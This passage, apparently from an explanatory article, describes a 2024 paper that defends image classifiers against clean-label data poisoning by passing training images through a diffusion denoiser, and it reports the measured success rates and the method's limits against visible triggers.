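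Another approach cleans every picture without deciding which ones are poisoned. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) runs the training set through a diffusion model before training. A diffusion model is a type of image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clear ones, and it removes the attacker's faint changes along with the noise. Against seven clean-label attacks, this cut the success rate to between 0% and 16%, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

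The method also has a guarantee, but it covers only changes below a certain size, like those made by the attacks in the test. The method offers much less protection against a visible trigger, because a denoising model that restores the scratches on a steel sheet will probably restore the chalk mark too.
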